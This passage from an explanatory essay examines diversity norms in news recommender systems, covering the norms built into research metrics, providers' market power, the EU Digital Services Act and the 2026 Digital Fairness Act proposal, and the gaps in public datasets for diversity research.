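Whoever rates the evidence also has power over the result. A finance ministry could declare its own forecast of a tax's cost to be established fact and have its critics' estimates removed. Raters should therefore be independent of both sides, avoid treating unsettled questions as settled, and revise their ratings when the evidence changes.

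The site should also compare the filter's error rates for the two sides. Suppose the filter wrongly removes 20% of sound articles against the tax and 5% of those in favour. Opponents would lose their best article more often, but counting the articles in the finished lists would not show this, because the solver would still find two for each side.

### The ideals that researchers have built in

In practice, whoever writes the metric often chooses the norm. Møller Hartley and Petrucci analysed 57 articles on diversity in news recommenders, published between 2011 and August 2024. Until 2018, the computer scientists among the authors mostly wanted diversity to keep users from getting bored. Later authors appealed to democracy, but most still measured the spread of topics, or of political views from left to right.

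Møller Hartley and Petrucci link this approach to liberal and competitive models of democracy, in which citizens mainly need information about the political actors competing for power. Other aims, such as letting citizens set the agenda or bringing together people who want to act on a problem, were rare, so D-RDW's deliberative target and PLD's shared issues are exceptions. This narrow view of politics also leaves out useful journalism. A feature on how families cut their heating bills would count as lifestyle coverage, even if readers learned more about the carbon tax from it than from a party leader's speech.

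One likely reason is that a left-right score is easier to compute than, say, a measure of whether an article helps neighbours organise a meeting. Researchers who use such a score have chosen a norm, even if they never discussed the alternatives.

### The power of providers

Providers choose whether to adopt the recommenders that researchers build, and according to one economic argument, that choice depends largely on market power. A social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, so people who dislike its ranking cannot leave without losing their contacts. A rival with a better ranking therefore struggles to attract them, and the established company can keep optimising for attention even if users and publishers would prefer something else.

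The evidence so far is consistent with this argument. LinkedIn and Aftenposten both kept their new rankings after tests in which messages or clicks held steady, so neither had to give up much. The argument is weaker for news sites, which readers can leave easily, and for public broadcasters, which have a legal or social mission besides revenue.

Outside feeds such as MySky reduce the provider's power because Bluesky users can switch to a different ranking without losing their contacts. A law that opened other large networks to outside feeds might therefore do more for normative recommenders than another diversity metric.

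### What EU law requires

Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) the first supranational regulation of the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. The DSA mainly requires disclosure, choice and risk management, and sets no target for diversity. Two of its articles deal directly with ranking.

Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders, and any options for changing them, in plain language in their terms and conditions. If a platform offers several ways to order content, it must let users reach that choice directly. The law firm Freshfields points out that search engines are exempt from the duty to explain parameters in their terms, and that platforms need not list every parameter. A platform could therefore disclose that it ranks by predicted interest and quality, and outsiders still could not tell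 what share of its political posts came from each party.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. That option does not have to be the default or show diverse content. For example, a list of the country's most-liked posts does not require profiling, but if most people support a carbon tax, the list may contain no posts opposing it.

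Neither article would apply to the invented news site, because the DSA defines online platforms as services that publish material their users supply. A newspaper that recommends only its own stories can choose its norm freely and has no duty under the DSA to disclose it.

Very large platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports a speech by EU commissioner Michael McGrath that listed disinformation risks linked to recommenders among these. A platform could respond with a normative re-ranker or choose another remedy. The Commission has begun to enforce the rules on ranking, and Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026) describes proceedings that cover addictive design and the transparency of recommenders.

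### Proposals from 2026 and a proposed right

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace an older directive on unfair commercial practices. The proposal followed a separate one on children's safety, the KIDS Act. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on the fairness act, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

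Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Act would treat a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then cover designs that hold people's attention without selling them anything. The ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it could reach a newspaper's app as well as a social network.

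Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered but rejected turning these features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves the work to users, much as cookie banners do. Of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to such features. Either way, switching off autoplay may shorten a visit, but it does not determine which views the visitor encounters.

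*A Right to Constructive Optimization* goes further than either proposal. It argues that very large platforms should have to optimise in ways that help people enjoy their fundamental rights and civic values. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, it says recommenders should promote self-development (the chance to learn and use one's abilities) and self-determination (having a say in the conditions of one's own life). It adds that they should do so under conditions of inclusivity, political equality, reasonableness and publicity.

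This right is an academic proposal, and no court can enforce it. Even if a legislature adopted it, somebody would still have to translate self-development into labels for content and target shares for each label. For now, the conditions are more useful for testing a proposed target. A secret party quota, for example, would fail the condition of publicity. Political equality would not settle which of the three rules in the party example to use, because supporters of each could appeal to it.

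### Data for diversity research

Researchers cannot test many of these norms with the data they have. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek found 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. Of these, 98 used MIND, the MSN News dataset. Only 30% of MIND's articles are news, and the political ones have only broad labels that do not distinguish between parties. None of the four most popular public datasets has viewpoint labels. Researchers could infer viewpoints from the full text of articles, but only one of the four, Ekstra Bladet's EB-NeRD, includes it.

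The datasets also cover short periods, from about two weeks to three months, and none includes a major election. Ekstra Bladet deliberately avoided elections because they might produce unusual behaviour. But a democratic norm matters most during an election campaign, and an earlier study at the same newspaper found that its recommenders led people to read more soft news during one. Longer records would also be needed to test whether a recommender makes people more tolerant or better informed over time.

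Competitions add to the problem. The organisers of the 2024 competition on EB-NeRD were interested in editorial values but chose the winner by AUC, and according to van Drunen and Vrijenhoek, every entry maximised accuracy alone.

European law does little to fill the gap. Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, but van Drunen and Vrijenhoek think it probably does not let researchers use the data to build alternative recommenders. The Data Governance Act exempts public broadcasters from its rules on sharing data, and the Data Act's access duties cover connected devices and public authorities. The Commission has offered €8 million for a shared "media data space", but clicks from different sites are hard to combine because people behave differently on differently designed pages.

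Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek suggest that public broadcasters publish datasets themselves, since they have varied content, working recommenders and a duty to inform everyone. Privacy limits what they can release, because researchers testing whether a norm works for minorities need to know who belongs to one and what they read, and those records could expose people's politics or religion if they leaked. A broadcaster could avoid part of this risk by publishing detailed labels for its articles and keeping sensitive information about readers on its own computers. Outside researchers could then submit a re-ranker for testing there and receive only the totals for each group.
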